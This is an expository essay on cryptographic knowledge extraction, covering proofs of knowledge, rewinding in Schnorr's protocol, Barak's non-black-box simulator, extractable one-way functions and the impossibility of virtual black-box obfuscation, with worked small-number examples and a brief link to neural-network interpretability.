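# Why white-box access to a program does not guarantee extracting what it knows

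## What it means to extract knowledge from a program

Cryptographers say that a program knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can recover the secret from it. The idea dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted identification schemes in which people prove they have a secret key without revealing it, and so had to define what it means for a machine to have a key. Some extractors only run the program and read its outputs, while others have its complete code. Even complete code does not guarantee that the secret can be extracted, although a program that computes with a secret must contain it in some form.

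Having a program's full code may not be enough to extract what it knows. In *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (2016, first presented in 2014), Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues describe a program that uses a key in its code to turn a public input into a secret number, applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and prints the result. The program computes the secret number in every run. Yet they proved that if a certain kind of obfuscation exists (a way of scrambling code without changing what it computes), no efficient procedure has more than a negligible chance of recovering that number from the scrambled code. A similar question comes up in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, where researchers have all of a network's weights and want to learn what it knows.

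### Efficient procedures and hard problems

Cryptographers call a procedure efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the security parameter, a number n that sets the size of keys and inputs. At n = 128, a procedure with n³ steps takes about two million steps, while a search through all 2ⁿ keys takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Public information can therefore completely determine a secret that would still take too long for anyone to compute.

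A lucky guess is always possible, so security claims allow an attacker a negligible probability of success. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, call a probability negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, the chance of guessing an n-bit key on the first try, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible. An attacker who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall.

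A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a randomly chosen input, every efficient procedure has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. The usual candidates come from number theory. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat, so they form a group of 11 elements. Computing 2⁷ in this group takes a few multiplications and gives 13. Recovering the exponent 7 from 13 is called finding a discrete logarithm. This can be done by trial and error with 11 elements, but nobody knows an efficient method for non-quantum computers in well-chosen groups whose size has hundreds of digits. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though nearly all of cryptography depends on their existence.

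A pseudorandom function is a function that anyone with its key can compute quickly. Without the key, no one can efficiently tell it from a function whose values were chosen at random, even after asking for its value on as many inputs as time permits. The program that Bitansky and colleagues describe uses such a function to compute the secret number from the public input.

The secrets that matter here are witnesses, which are secrets that one can check efficiently after finding them. The exponent 7 is a witness for the number 13 in the small group above, because anyone can compute 2⁷ and compare. A prime factor is a witness that a number is composite. The check gives extraction a clear standard of success. A procedure succeeds if it produces a string that passes, so nobody has to decide what the program "really" had in it.

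With black-box access to a program, one can only run it on chosen inputs and see its outputs. White-box access provides the program's full description, which is the code for an ordinary program and the architecture and weights for a neural network.

### Why a stored copy is the wrong test

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) defines knowledge relative to the receiver's computing power. A message conveys knowledge if it carries the result of a computation that the receiver could not have done alone. A string of n random bits therefore contains n bits of information but no knowledge, since the receiver could have produced such a string by tossing coins. The paper applies this definition to proofs in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier, who has limited computing time, checks the claim by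 asking questions. It measures how much knowledge the verifier gains beyond the fact that the claim is true.

Knowing a thing is different from possessing data that determine it. *Extractable Functions*, a set of talk slides by Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, gives two examples, both of which assume that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. A person can hold an encryption of a message without knowing the message, or know that a number is composite without knowing any of its factors.

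Every composite number has factors, so the existence of a factor does not show that a program knows it. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987) reports an informal definition that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had given in a parenthesis: a program A knows S if some polynomial-time machine with complete control over A prints S after interacting with it. The paper notes that this definition covers cases where S is in a part of the code that A never reads, appears only briefly on the work tape, or emerges only from a complicated calculation on the results of many runs.

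Searching the memory for a copy of S would miss most of these cases. In his lecture notes *On Σ-protocols*, Damgård (2010) considers two alternatives. One could require that the information appear in memory at some point, or accept that it is encoded in the program, but then it is unclear how to establish that it is there. Cryptographers avoid the problem by asking only whether somebody can extract the information, because if they can, the program contained it in whatever sense matters.

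Feige and colleagues apply the idea to a program said to know the prime factors of a number N. A questioner sends random numbers, and the program returns a square root modulo N for each one that is a square modulo N, roughly one in four. These replies do not help the questioner factor N. But a questioner who chooses a number and sends its square can use the replies to factor N. Suppose N is 77 and she sends 9, the square of 3. The program may return 52, which is also a root, since 52² = 2704 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77. The difference 52 − 3 = 49 shares the factor 7 with 77, so she has factored N. If the program returns 3 or −3 instead, she tries another number. So the program knows the factors, although none of its replies contains one.

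A small change to the questions breaks the argument. Suppose the questioner sends r and asks for a root of r² modulo N. The program answers every time, but this doesn't show that it knows the factors of N, because r is itself a root. Feige and colleagues also consider a questioner who sends r and asks for a root of f(r), where f is a one-way function. She can no longer choose a number whose root she already has, and they advise her to be wary, since the program may be using a shortcut like the one for r². The program performs equally well in all these cases, but they differ in whether anyone can use its answers to factor N. I think this is the best argument for defining knowledge by extraction.

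Bellare and Goldreich gave the definition its standard form. To say that a prover knows a witness, on their reading, is to say that it "can be modified" so that it outputs the witness, and the modifications they allow are efficient algorithms that send the prover messages and read its replies. Let p be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and let κ, the knowledge error, be roughly the probability that a prover could do so without knowing a witness. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must output a witness, and its expected number of steps must stay below

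(a fixed polynomial in the length of the public input) / (p − κ).

The extractor must work faster when the prover convinces the verifier more often. Earlier definitions required extraction only from provers whose chance of success was non-negligible, meaning that it stays above 1/nᶜ for some fixed c. Bellare and Goldreich objected that "non-negligible" is then not the opposite of "negligible". Their example is a prover given an endless series of logical formulas, in which the longest clause has size k and every value of k keeps recurring. The prover convinces the verifier with probability 1/nᵏ, where n is the length of the formula. That probability is neither negligible nor non-negligible, so the older definitions required too little extraction from such a prover, or none.

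### Rewinding Schnorr's protocol

The identification protocol of the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows an extractor at work. The prover has a secret exponent x and has published h = gˣ, where g generates a group. In the group of order 11 above, g is 2. Let the secret be x = 7, so that h = 13. One run has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends a = gʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
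3. The prover answers s = r + cx, reckoned modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if gˢ equals a·hᶜ.

Suppose the prover picks r = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8. The verifier sends the challenge 2, and the prover answers with s = 3 + 2·7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2⁶ and 8·13², gets 18 modulo 23 for both, and accepts.

An extractor now takes the verifier's place. It records the answer 6, puts the program back to the moment just after it sent a = 8, and sends the challenge 5. The random number r is still 3, so the new answer is s = 3 + 5·7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Cryptographers call this rewinding. The extractor has two equations with the same unknown r:

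6 = r + 2x  
5 = r + 5x  (both modulo 11)

Subtraction removes r and leaves x = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3). Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 7, because 8·7 = 56 = 5·11 + 1, which is 1 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 7, which 2⁷ = 13 confirms.

Extraction works only if r stays the same. If the program drew a fresh r after each restart, every new answer would add a new unknown, and the extractor would always be one equation short. A real verifier is in this position because it cannot rewind the prover and sees only one answer for each r. If it follows the protocol, it learns nothing from a run that it could not have produced alone. It can pick the challenge 2 and the answer 6 first and then solve for the opening message, a = 2⁶/13² = 8, which reproduces the run above without using x. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity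 of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper, make it the general test that a protocol gives away no extra knowledge if the verifier could have computed what it sees by itself. They require this even when the verifier cheats, and Damgård notes that nobody knows whether Schnorr's protocol with long challenges meets the test in that case.

An impostor who lacks x can use the same trick by guessing the challenge and preparing an opening message that fits it. The impostor passes if the guess is right, which happens one time in eight with three-bit challenges, the longest the small group allows. In general, the knowledge error is 1/2ᵗ for challenges of t bits. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same opening message could compute x by the subtraction above.

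An extractor has to work even on real programs that may fail some of the time. Damgård uses a table with a row for each set of random choices the prover can make, a column for each challenge, and a 1 wherever the prover's answer passes. The extractor needs two 1s in the same row. If a fraction ε of all entries are 1s, it tries entries at random until it finds a 1, which takes 1/ε tries on average. It then rewinds the prover to stay in that row and tries other challenges. The row may have no second 1, so Damgård adds a cut-off at which the extractor gives up and starts over. A counting argument shows that more than half of the 1s lie in rows where at least a fraction ε/2 of the entries are 1s. He derives from this that more than one attempt in eight succeeds and that the expected time stays proportional to 1/ε. Provers whose success rate is barely above an impostor's need a separate procedure,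 which searches whole rows.

The extractor only needed to restart the program with the same random choices. It would have worked as well on a program that stores 7, one that stores 3 and 4 and adds them, or one that recomputes the exponent each time. Feige and colleagues likewise argue that because their own extractor has to work for every prover, it makes little sense for it to analyse any particular prover's program, and that being able to reset and rerun the prover is enough. Bellare and Goldreich go further and leave out the program, treating a prover as a function from the conversation so far to the next message. Rewinding then means evaluating this function on two conversations that begin the same way.

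### What full code adds

White-box access to an efficient program is at least as useful for extraction as query access with rewinding. Someone who has the code can run it on any input, fix its random choices, copy its state and restart it at will. They can therefore use any extractor that works by queries, running the program themselves to answer each query, and they can also watch the memory while it runs.

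This holds only for efficient programs. Bellare and Goldreich allow provers unlimited computing power and count each query as a single step, however long the prover takes to answer. Such a prover's code may be useless to an efficient extractor that has to run it unaided. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made a similar point in 1985, noting that a built-in description of the prover does not help a machine much if the prover's algorithm is too slow to run. The programs in the puzzle all run in polynomial time, so the guarantee holds for them.

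A much stronger claim is that white-box access is always sufficient, meaning that whenever an efficient program computes with a witness, some efficient procedure can extract the witness from its code. Rewinding does not support this claim. As Bitansky and colleagues explain, rewinding needs several rounds of interaction, and a program that prints a single value f(x) and stops gives an extractor no chance to send a second challenge. If the program picks x with a pseudorandom function of its input, queries on other inputs do not help either, and a black-box extractor must invert f. Cryptographers have built extractors that overcome some of the limits of rewinding by using the code itself, so code is sometimes strictly more useful than queries. Whether it is always useful enough depends on what an efficient procedure can work out from it, and the code of the program in the puzzle may be obfuscated.

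## How an extractor can use a program's code

Cryptographers first found a use for a program's code, beyond running it, while working on simulators. A simulator is an efficient procedure that works without the prover's secret and produces a conversation that can't be efficiently distinguished from a real one between the prover and a given verifier. The trick that reproduced a run of Schnorr's protocol without x is a simulator, but only for a verifier that follows the rules. A cheating verifier may run any efficient program, and the simulator has to work for all of them. It often does so by extracting something from the verifier's program that the verifier would not reveal in a live conversation, so a limit on simulation can also be a limit on extraction.

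### What rewinding cannot do

In *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier*, Barak (2008) compares rewinding to editing a film. A basketball player who scores with one shot in ten has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making ten in a row in front of an audience. A film crew that keeps only the hits needs about a hundred shots to show the same streak. A simulator likewise keeps only its successful attempts.

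Rewinding works as long as the simulator can retry in small steps. Suppose a verifier sends 40 three-bit challenges, one after another. The simulator guesses each challenge in advance, rewinds when the guess is wrong, and needs about eight tries per challenge, or 320 total. If the verifier sends all 40 challenges in one message, the simulator has to guess 120 bits at once, which takes about 2¹²⁰ tries. Protocols with few messages are therefore hard to simulate by rewinding.

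Goldreich and Krawczyk proved in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, first presented in 1990, that no cleverer way of rewinding solves the problem. They considered black-box simulation, in which a single simulator handles every verifier and uses the verifier's program only by sending it messages and reading its replies. They showed that if a three-message protocol gives an impostor only a negligible chance of success, it can have a black-box simulator only when an efficient randomised procedure can decide, without a prover, whether the statements being proved are true. Cryptographers call such statements trivial because nobody needs a proof of them. The same holds for any constant number of messages if the honest verifier sends only random coin tosses.

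Simulation is difficult when the verifier computes its challenge by applying a pseudorandom function to the prover's opening message. After rewinding, the simulator gets the same challenge unless it changes the opening message, in which case the new challenge is unpredictable. The simulator is then in the same position as an impostor facing an honest verifier. If it could still produce conversations that the verifier accepts, one could decide whether a statement is true without a prover by running the simulator on it. The simulator would succeed on true statements and fail on false ones, because impostors fail on false ones.

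The result is tight, because black-box simulators exist for three-message protocols that leave an impostor a constant chance of success, and for some four-message protocols for non-trivial statements. Goldreich and Krawczyk pointed out that the definition of zero knowledge is much broader than black-box simulation, since it allows each verifier its own simulator, tailored to its program. But every zero-knowledge protocol known at the time had a black-box simulator, and they found it hard to imagine how anyone could exploit the extra freedom.

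### Barak's simulator

Barak's doctoral thesis, *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography*, describes a common intuition that the only useful thing one can do with a program is run it on chosen inputs. Working out what a program does from its code is hard, and for some properties it is provably impossible in general. A simulator that used the verifier's code for anything besides running it seemed to need this kind of reverse engineering. In 2001 Barak found a simulator that uses the code without having to work out what it does.

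Barak's protocol uses a method of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, in which the prover proves that either the statement is true or the prover has a certain trapdoor. The proof is witness-indistinguishable, which means that the verifier cannot tell which alternative the prover relied on. A real prover must be unable to get the trapdoor, but a simulator must be able to. In earlier protocols the simulator got it by rewinding the verifier, whereas in Barak's protocol the trapdoor is the verifier's own code.

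The simplest version handles verifiers whose program has at most 2n bits, where n is the security parameter. It also needs a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The receiver cannot see what is inside, and the sender cannot change it later. The protocol has three stages:

1. The prover sends a commitment z to a string of 3n bits.
2. The verifier sends a random string r of n bits.
3. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the statement is true, or the string inside z is a program that prints r when it runs on the input z.

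An honest prover puts 3n zeros in the envelope and uses its real witness in the third stage. To prove a false statement, a cheating prover would have to rely on the program in the envelope, but it has to seal the envelope before it sees r. The envelope contains at most one program, and that program prints at most one string when it runs on z, so the chance that a random r matches that string is at most 1/2ⁿ.

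The simulator does have the verifier's code. It copies the part that computes the reply to the prover's first message, with the verifier's random choices filled in. To keep this program within 3n bits, it generates those choices from a short random seed. It seals the program in the envelope and sends the envelope z to the verifier. The verifier computes its reply r by running the same code on z, so the sealed program prints r on input z. The second alternative in stage three is now true, and the simulator can prove it with the program and the coins it used to seal the envelope.

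The simulator can put a program in z that predicts r, the verifier's reply to z, because the program takes z as an input and so can be written before z exists. Suppose the verifier multiplies z by 7919 and sends back the last n bits. The simulator commits to that rule, and it would do the same with a rule that nobody could understand. A black-box simulator would fail if the verifier computed r from z with a pseudorandom function, because r would look random until somebody ran the verifier on z, and by then the contents of z would already be fixed.

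When the verifier's program can have any length and any polynomial running time, it may be too long to fit in the envelope. Barak therefore commits to a hash of the program, a short fingerprint computed so that nobody can efficiently find two strings that share one. Many programs have the same fingerprint, so a cheating prover might try to find a suitable program after seeing r. Barak showed that this strategy fails for efficient provers. If a prover could do it for many values of r, running it twice with the same envelope but different random strings would yield two programs that print different strings but have the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair is assumed to be infeasible.

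The other complication is that no single polynomial bounds every verifier's running time. One verifier may take n² steps and another n⁵⁰. The proof in stage three has to cover each of these computations, but the party checking it has limited time. Barak therefore used universal arguments, which are proof systems in which checking the proof takes far less time than the computation it covers. The simulator produces the proof, and its work grows with the verifier's running time.

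The finished protocol has a constant number of messages, and the verifier sends only random coins. Goldreich and Krawczyk had proved that no black-box simulator can exist for a protocol of this kind. Barak's simulator never retries, so its running time has a fixed polynomial bound, whereas rewinding simulators for such short protocols have a bound only on their average running time. But his protocols all use more than three messages, and he left the three-message case open.

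Barak remarks that his simulator arguably does not reverse-engineer the verifier's code. It transforms the code heavily to prove things about it, for instance by turning a computation into a logical formula, but the transformation is mechanical and works for every program. The simulator would still work if the verifier's code were scrambled beyond recognition, because scrambled code that computes the same replies still predicts r. Barak therefore refuted the intuition that code is only useful for running, but his method does not help anyone understand code. Bitansky and Paneth later found a method that needs neither universal arguments nor collision-resistant hashing, described in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*.

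Barak's thesis also applies its techniques to a smart card that proves some statement. The card's owner has black-box access, so they can feed it any inputs and examine its outputs. One can design the card so that the owner learns nothing from this except that the statement is true. Yet Barak argues that someone with white-box access, who opened the card and examined its internal workings, could extract a witness for the statement. No extractor that only queries and resets the card could do this, since the owner could run that extractor too.

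### The knowledge-of-exponent assumption

All these methods still need several rounds of interaction, so they do not help with a program that prints one value and stops. For such programs, cryptographers instead assumed that extractors exist. Ivan Damgård proposed the first such assumption, the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, in 1991.

A small example uses the group of 11 elements modulo 23, with two public elements, g = 4 and h = 9. A program can print a pair of the form (gˣ, hˣ) by picking an exponent, say x = 7, computing 4⁷ = 8 and 9⁷ = 4 modulo 23, and printing (8, 4). Only 11 of the 121 pairs of group elements have this form, so a random pair has a 1 in 11 chance of having it. In a group whose size q has hundreds of digits, the chance is 1 in q, so guessing is hopeless.

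The assumption is that an efficient program given random g and h cannot print a pair (gˣ, hˣ) without in some sense having x. More exactly, for every efficient program that prints such a pair, there is an efficient extractor that takes the same g and h, along with the program's random choices, and prints x. The extractor may depend on the program in any way.

The elements g and h must be random to prevent one obvious way of cheating. For example, 4⁸ = 9 modulo 23. Someone who knows this can pick any element of the group, say 13, and raise it to the 8th power to get 2. The pair (13, 2) has the right form, since 4⁹ = 13 and 9⁹ = 2, but this person never computed the exponent 9. In a large group with random g and h, finding the exponent that turns g into h is the discrete logarithm problem again. The assumption is that there are no other ways of cheating either, including ones nobody has thought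 of.

Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka used an assumption of this type in 1998 to construct a three-message zero-knowledge protocol, which Goldreich and Krawczyk had shown to be impossible with black-box simulators. Such a protocol again relies on a trapdoor. The verifier picks a secret number u and sends f(u) for some one-way function f, and the prover shows that it has either a witness for the statement or an input that f maps to f(u). A real prover cannot invert f. The simulator has the verifier's program, so it runs the extractor for that program and gets u or another input that f maps to f(u).

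Barak reports that Hada and Tanaka called their own assumption unreasonable, and he later described it as having a strong flavour of reverse engineering. Their simulator has to find a number that the verifier's code computes, and they assume that it can. In Barak's own protocol, the simulator has the trapdoor as soon as it receives the code.

### Extractable functions

Canetti and Dakdouk's *Towards a Theory of Extractable Functions* generalised the assumption to other functions, in the way that the notion of a one-way function generalises the discrete logarithm problem. A function is extractable if any program that prints one of its outputs must "know" an input that gives this output. The identity function is trivially extractable, since its output is its input. A one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves is not extractable, because every n-bit string is an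 output and a program can print a random one without knowing the corresponding input. The useful extractable functions are hard to invert, but the only way to produce an output is to start from an input.

The definition needs a family of functions fₑ, one for each key e. With a single function f, someone could compute f(x) and give it to a program as auxiliary input, meaning information from outside. The program would print f(x), and an extractor with the same information would have to invert f to find x. Choosing the key at random, independently of the auxiliary input, prevents this.

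Bitansky and colleagues define an extractable one-way function by two conditions. The first is that fₑ is one-way for a random key e, even against someone who knows e. The second is that for every efficient program A there is an efficient extractor E such that, for every auxiliary input z of polynomial length, the following probability over the random key e is negligible:

Pr[ A(e, z) is an output of fₑ, but fₑ(E(e, z)) ≠ A(e, z) ].

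Whenever A prints a genuine output, E finds an input that produces it, except in a negligible fraction of cases. If several inputs produce that output, E may find a different one from the one A used. A's random choices count as part of z, so E has them too. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fits this pattern if the key is the pair (g, h) and the function maps x to (gˣ, hˣ).

For every program A, there must be an extractor E that works for every auxiliary input z. E may depend on A, but it must be fixed before anyone chooses z. Cryptographers require this because they use extractable functions inside larger protocols, where a cheating program can pick up information from other parts of the protocol before it computes its output. Nobody can foresee that information when choosing the extractor. If E were chosen after z, it could have facts about z built into it that no efficient procedure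 could have worked out.

This demand is much stronger than it may appear, because z can itself be a program. Let A be an interpreter that runs z as code on the key e. A single extractor must then find the hidden input for every program z of polynomial length, including deliberately scrambled ones. Hada and Tanaka noticed this difficulty before Bitansky and colleagues used it as the starting point for their impossibility theorem.

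Nobody had an explicit extractor for any of the early candidates, including the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. Cryptographers simply assumed that one exists for each program, which is hard to test. The assumption that factoring is hard is easier to test, because a sceptic who claims to have a fast method can factor a large number supplied by someone else, and one multiplication checks the answer. A sceptic about knowledge of exponents could publish a program that prints pairs of the right form, but would also have to show that no efficient extractor exists for that program, and no quick test can establish this. Bitansky and colleagues count this against such assumptions. They also see reason for doubt in the need for a non-black-box extractor, because cryptographers understand non-black-box methods and their limits rather poorly.

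Canetti and Dakdouk connected extraction to obfuscation by studying functions f(x, r) that take a random string r along with the input x. In their test, a program prints f(x, r₀) for an x and r₀ of its own choice, then receives a fresh random r₁ and must print f(x, r₁) for the same x. Suppose some program passes this test often enough, but every efficient extractor fails to find x. Then the program and its private data together are obfuscated code that computes f(x, r) for any r it receives and hides x from everyone who reads it. Canetti and Dakdouk concluded that every family of such functions is either extractable or obfuscatable, in a weak sense of both words that requires success only with non-negligible probability. They obtained similar but weaker results for programs that print a single value. Assuming that a function is extractable is therefore close to assuming that a certain kind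 of obfuscation does not exist for it.

Despite these doubts, a good deal of cryptography relies on knowledge assumptions. One example is the succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK, which is a proof, sent as one short message, that its maker has a witness. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could check the witness itself. Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* that SNARKs cannot have a black-box extractor in the standard model, which lacks the idealised random function that cryptographers sometimes give to all parties. In that model, the claim that a SNARK's maker knows a witness therefore depends on an extractor that uses the maker's code.

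### The first explicit extractor

Bitansky and colleagues were the first to construct an extractable one-way function with an explicit extractor. The extractor works for any polynomial-time program whose auxiliary input is shorter than the function's output.

In their slides, Bitansky and colleagues credit Barak with the principle "If You Can't Extract What's inside the Head, Extract the Head." The idea goes back to a variant of Barak's protocol in which the verifier first sends a random string of 6n bits. The trapdoor is any program that prints the string within the time limit and is less than half as long. A truly random string almost never has such a short program. But if the verifier's string comes from a short program, the simulator has that program and therefore the trapdoor.

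We can turn this into a function using a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that nobody can efficiently tell from a random one. Let f(s) be the 2,000-bit string that the generator makes from a 1,000-bit seed s. A witness for a string y is any program of at most 1,000 bits that prints y. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs that short, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 2,000 bits, a random one has a witness with probability less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

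Witnesses are hard to find, even for strings that come from the generator. Suppose an efficient procedure often found a short program for f(s). It would almost always fail on truly random strings, because almost none of them have a short program. The procedure could therefore distinguish the generator's strings from random ones, which is assumed to be infeasible.

A witness here is a program of at most 1,000 bits that prints y. If the extractor has the code of a program that prints y, and that program has at most 1,000 bits including its auxiliary input, the extractor can simply output the program as the witness.

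The limit on auxiliary input is essential. A program with 2,000 bits of auxiliary input could receive a string y that someone else made from a secret seed, and print it. The program's description would be too long to serve as a witness, so an extractor would have to find a witness from y alone, which is hard. Random choices also count towards the limit, but for many purposes a program that needs more of them than the limit allows can use a generator to stretch a short seed.

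### Checking the witness quickly

This is not yet quite an extractable one-way function, because the definition requires an input that the function maps to y, and a program that prints y is not such an input. Bitansky and colleagues solve this by changing the function so that it accepts programs as inputs. The function must then check that the program prints y, and the obvious way to check is to run it.

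But the function has to run in some fixed polynomial time, and no single polynomial bounds the running time of all the programs it would have to run. If the function stopped after n³ steps, it would reject a cheating program that takes n⁴. Attaching a string of length t to each witness would allow t steps of running time, but then the witness's length would depend on the cheating program, and Bitansky and colleagues did not know how to use such a function in the protocols they had in mind. Barak had faced the same difficulty with his verifiers.

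The solution is a delegation scheme, a proof system for claims of the form "program M prints v within t steps". The prover does work polynomial in t, since it must run the computation. The verifier's work grows only as a power of the logarithm of t. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the base-2 logarithm, from about 20 to about 40. The proofs depend on a reference string σ, generated at random beforehand. An efficient cheater has only a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof of a false claim.

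The finished function g has several inputs, one of which is a flag i of n bits. Let b be the largest program length that the extractor should handle, and let the generator now stretch n bits to b + n bits. The flag determines what g does:

- If i is neither all zeros nor all ones, g takes the normal branch. It stretches a seed s into a string v, generates a reference string σ from another random input, and outputs (σ, v).
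- If i is all zeros, g takes the trapdoor branch. Its other inputs are a reference string σ, a program M of b bits, a string v and a proof π. It checks that σ is valid and that π proves that M prints v. If both checks succeed, it outputs (σ, v), and otherwise an error symbol.
- If i is all ones, g outputs the error symbol.

A random input leads to the normal branch except with probability 2/2ⁿ, so in ordinary use nobody ever sees the trapdoor branch. The extractor depends on it. Given a cheating program that prints (σ, v), the extractor does the following:

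1. It runs the program to get σ and v.
2. It writes down the program's description, with its auxiliary input built in, as M.
3. It computes a proof π that M prints v, which takes time polynomial in the running time of the program.
4. It returns the all-zeros flag together with σ, M, v and π.

Applying g to the extractor's output gives (σ, v) again, so the extractor has found an ordinary preimage. If the program prints the error symbol, the extractor returns the all-ones flag. The same extractor works for every program within the length limit, although the definition allows a different extractor for each program.

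The function also remains one-way. Someone without the code that produced a random output (σ, v) could try to invert it in either branch. A preimage in the normal branch would contain a seed for v, and recovering seeds would break the generator. A preimage in the trapdoor branch would contain a b-bit program and a proof that the program prints v. If v were replaced by a truly random string of b + n bits, an efficient inverter would have to succeed about as often, because it cannot distinguish the two. But except with probability 1/2ⁿ, no b-bit program prints the random string, so the inverter would have to produce proofs of a false claim. The delegation scheme rules this out, provided that it stays sound when the cheater can choose among the 2ᵇ possible programs after seeing σ.

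The trapdoor branch needs a delegation scheme whose proofs anyone can check, because g has to check them using only its inputs. In 2016 Bitansky and colleagues wrote that assuming such schemes exist is perhaps not standard, though the assumption can be tested in the usual way, and there were several candidates. They also gave a version based on a more established assumption, that a problem called learning with errors is hard. In that version only someone with private information can check the proofs, so g cannot have a trapdoor branch. The extractor then finds a program and a proof that satisfy an agreed relation to the output, instead of a preimage. They showed that this is still enough for three-message zero-knowledge protocols against verifiers with limited auxiliary input. Rewinding fails for three messages even against such verifiers, so the extractor achieves something that no number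 of queries could.

However, the extractor recovers very little of what we would normally call the program's knowledge. If the limit b is 10,000 bits and the seed has 1,000, a program has room to store a scrambled seed, unscramble it in every run, and print the string the generator makes from it. The extractor returns the program's own description and a proof that it works, neither of which brings anyone closer to finding the seed. The description counts as the secret only because Bitansky and colleagues designed the function to accept it as one. For a function without such a branch, like the one that maps x to 2ˣ modulo 23, a copy of the program is useless as an answer.

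The trick also depends on an output having more than one preimage. In the example, the string has one preimage that contains the seed and another that contains the program. If a function is one-to-one, the extractor has to find the same input that the program used. Bitansky and colleagues listed as an open question whether one-to-one one-way functions can be extractable, even against programs with no auxiliary input. The function in the knowledge-of-exponent assumption is one-to-one, since 7 is the only exponent modulo 11 that gives the pair (8, 4). An extractor for it would recover the actual secret, but the existence of such an extractor is only an assumption.

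## What obfuscation can and cannot hide

An obfuscator is a procedure that turns a program into one that computes the same function but is hard to understand. The new program may be larger and slower, but only polynomially so. Programmers have long had informal tricks for this, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, suggested publishing an encryption program so confusing that its readers could encrypt messages but not work out how to decrypt them. The theory came much later. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) asked what an obfuscator could guarantee.

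### The virtual black box

The most natural guarantee is that obfuscated code is worth no more than a black box. Whatever someone can compute efficiently from the code, they could also compute efficiently from queries alone. Barak and colleagues called this the virtual black-box property. It requires that for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program C, the difference

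| Pr[ A(O(C)) = 1 ] − Pr[ Sᶜ = 1 ] |

is negligible in the size of C. Here O(C) is the obfuscated program, and Sᶜ means that S can query C and knows its size but never sees its code.

In this definition, the attacker A outputs a single bit. If A could print longer strings, it could print O(C) itself, which is a working program for the function. When C computes a pseudorandom function, nobody can write such a program from queries alone, so every obfuscator would trivially fail. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest version of the property, which makes their impossibility proof as strong as possible.

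### Two programs that no obfuscator can protect

Two programs, C and D, use the same two random 128-bit strings, a and b. C prints b if its input is a, and 128 zeros otherwise. D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that program on a, and prints 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query C has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a with each query. Querying D doesn't help, because D prints 0 unless it receives a program that turns a into b, and writing one takes another lucky guess. This person can't distinguish C from a program Z that always prints zeros.

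Someone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get 1. If they had Z instead of C, they would get 0, unless b happened to be all zeros. So the code lets them tell C from Z, which they can't do with queries alone. They don't need to understand either program, and obfuscation cannot stop them, because the obfuscated C still prints b on input a and the obfuscated D still runs whatever program it receives.

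D needs a time limit because a program given to it might never stop. C takes only a few steps and obfuscation slows it down only polynomially, so a fixed polynomial limit gives D enough time to run the obfuscated C.

The definition concerns one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues merged C and D into a single program F with a switch. F behaves like C when the switch is 0 and like D when it is 1. An attacker makes two copies of F's obfuscated code, sets one switch to 0 and the other to 1, and feeds the first copy to the second.

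This works for programs that accept inputs of any length. Cryptographers usually work with circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed input length, and the obfuscated F is too long to be its own input. The solution is a version of D that never takes in a whole program. It outputs the bits of a in encrypted form. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it also returns the encrypted result. The attacker can therefore run C gate by gate on the encrypted bits of a, without seeing a. This produces the encrypted bits of b, and D prints a when it receives them.

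The encryption requires one-way functions, but Barak and colleagues also showed that if an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator existed, one-way functions would too. They therefore proved, without any unproven assumption, that no efficient obfuscator has the virtual black-box property for all circuits.

They then added a third part to the program, which outputs the complete description of D and another random string c when given the input a. From any program that computes the same function, however scrambled, an efficient extractor can use D to find a, then use a to find everything else and rebuild the original source code. No efficient black-box procedure, which can only query the program, can even distinguish c from an unrelated random string. Like Barak's simulator, this extractor feeds code into a computation without analysing it. The simulation technique of Bitansky and Paneth starts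 from the same impossibility result.

Such programs are contrived to prove a theorem. Barak and colleagues used the same method to construct encryption schemes, signature schemes and pseudorandom functions that are secure in the usual sense, but whose keys anyone can compute from any program that implements them. These constructions are also contrived, so the result does not rule out protecting ordinary pseudorandom functions.

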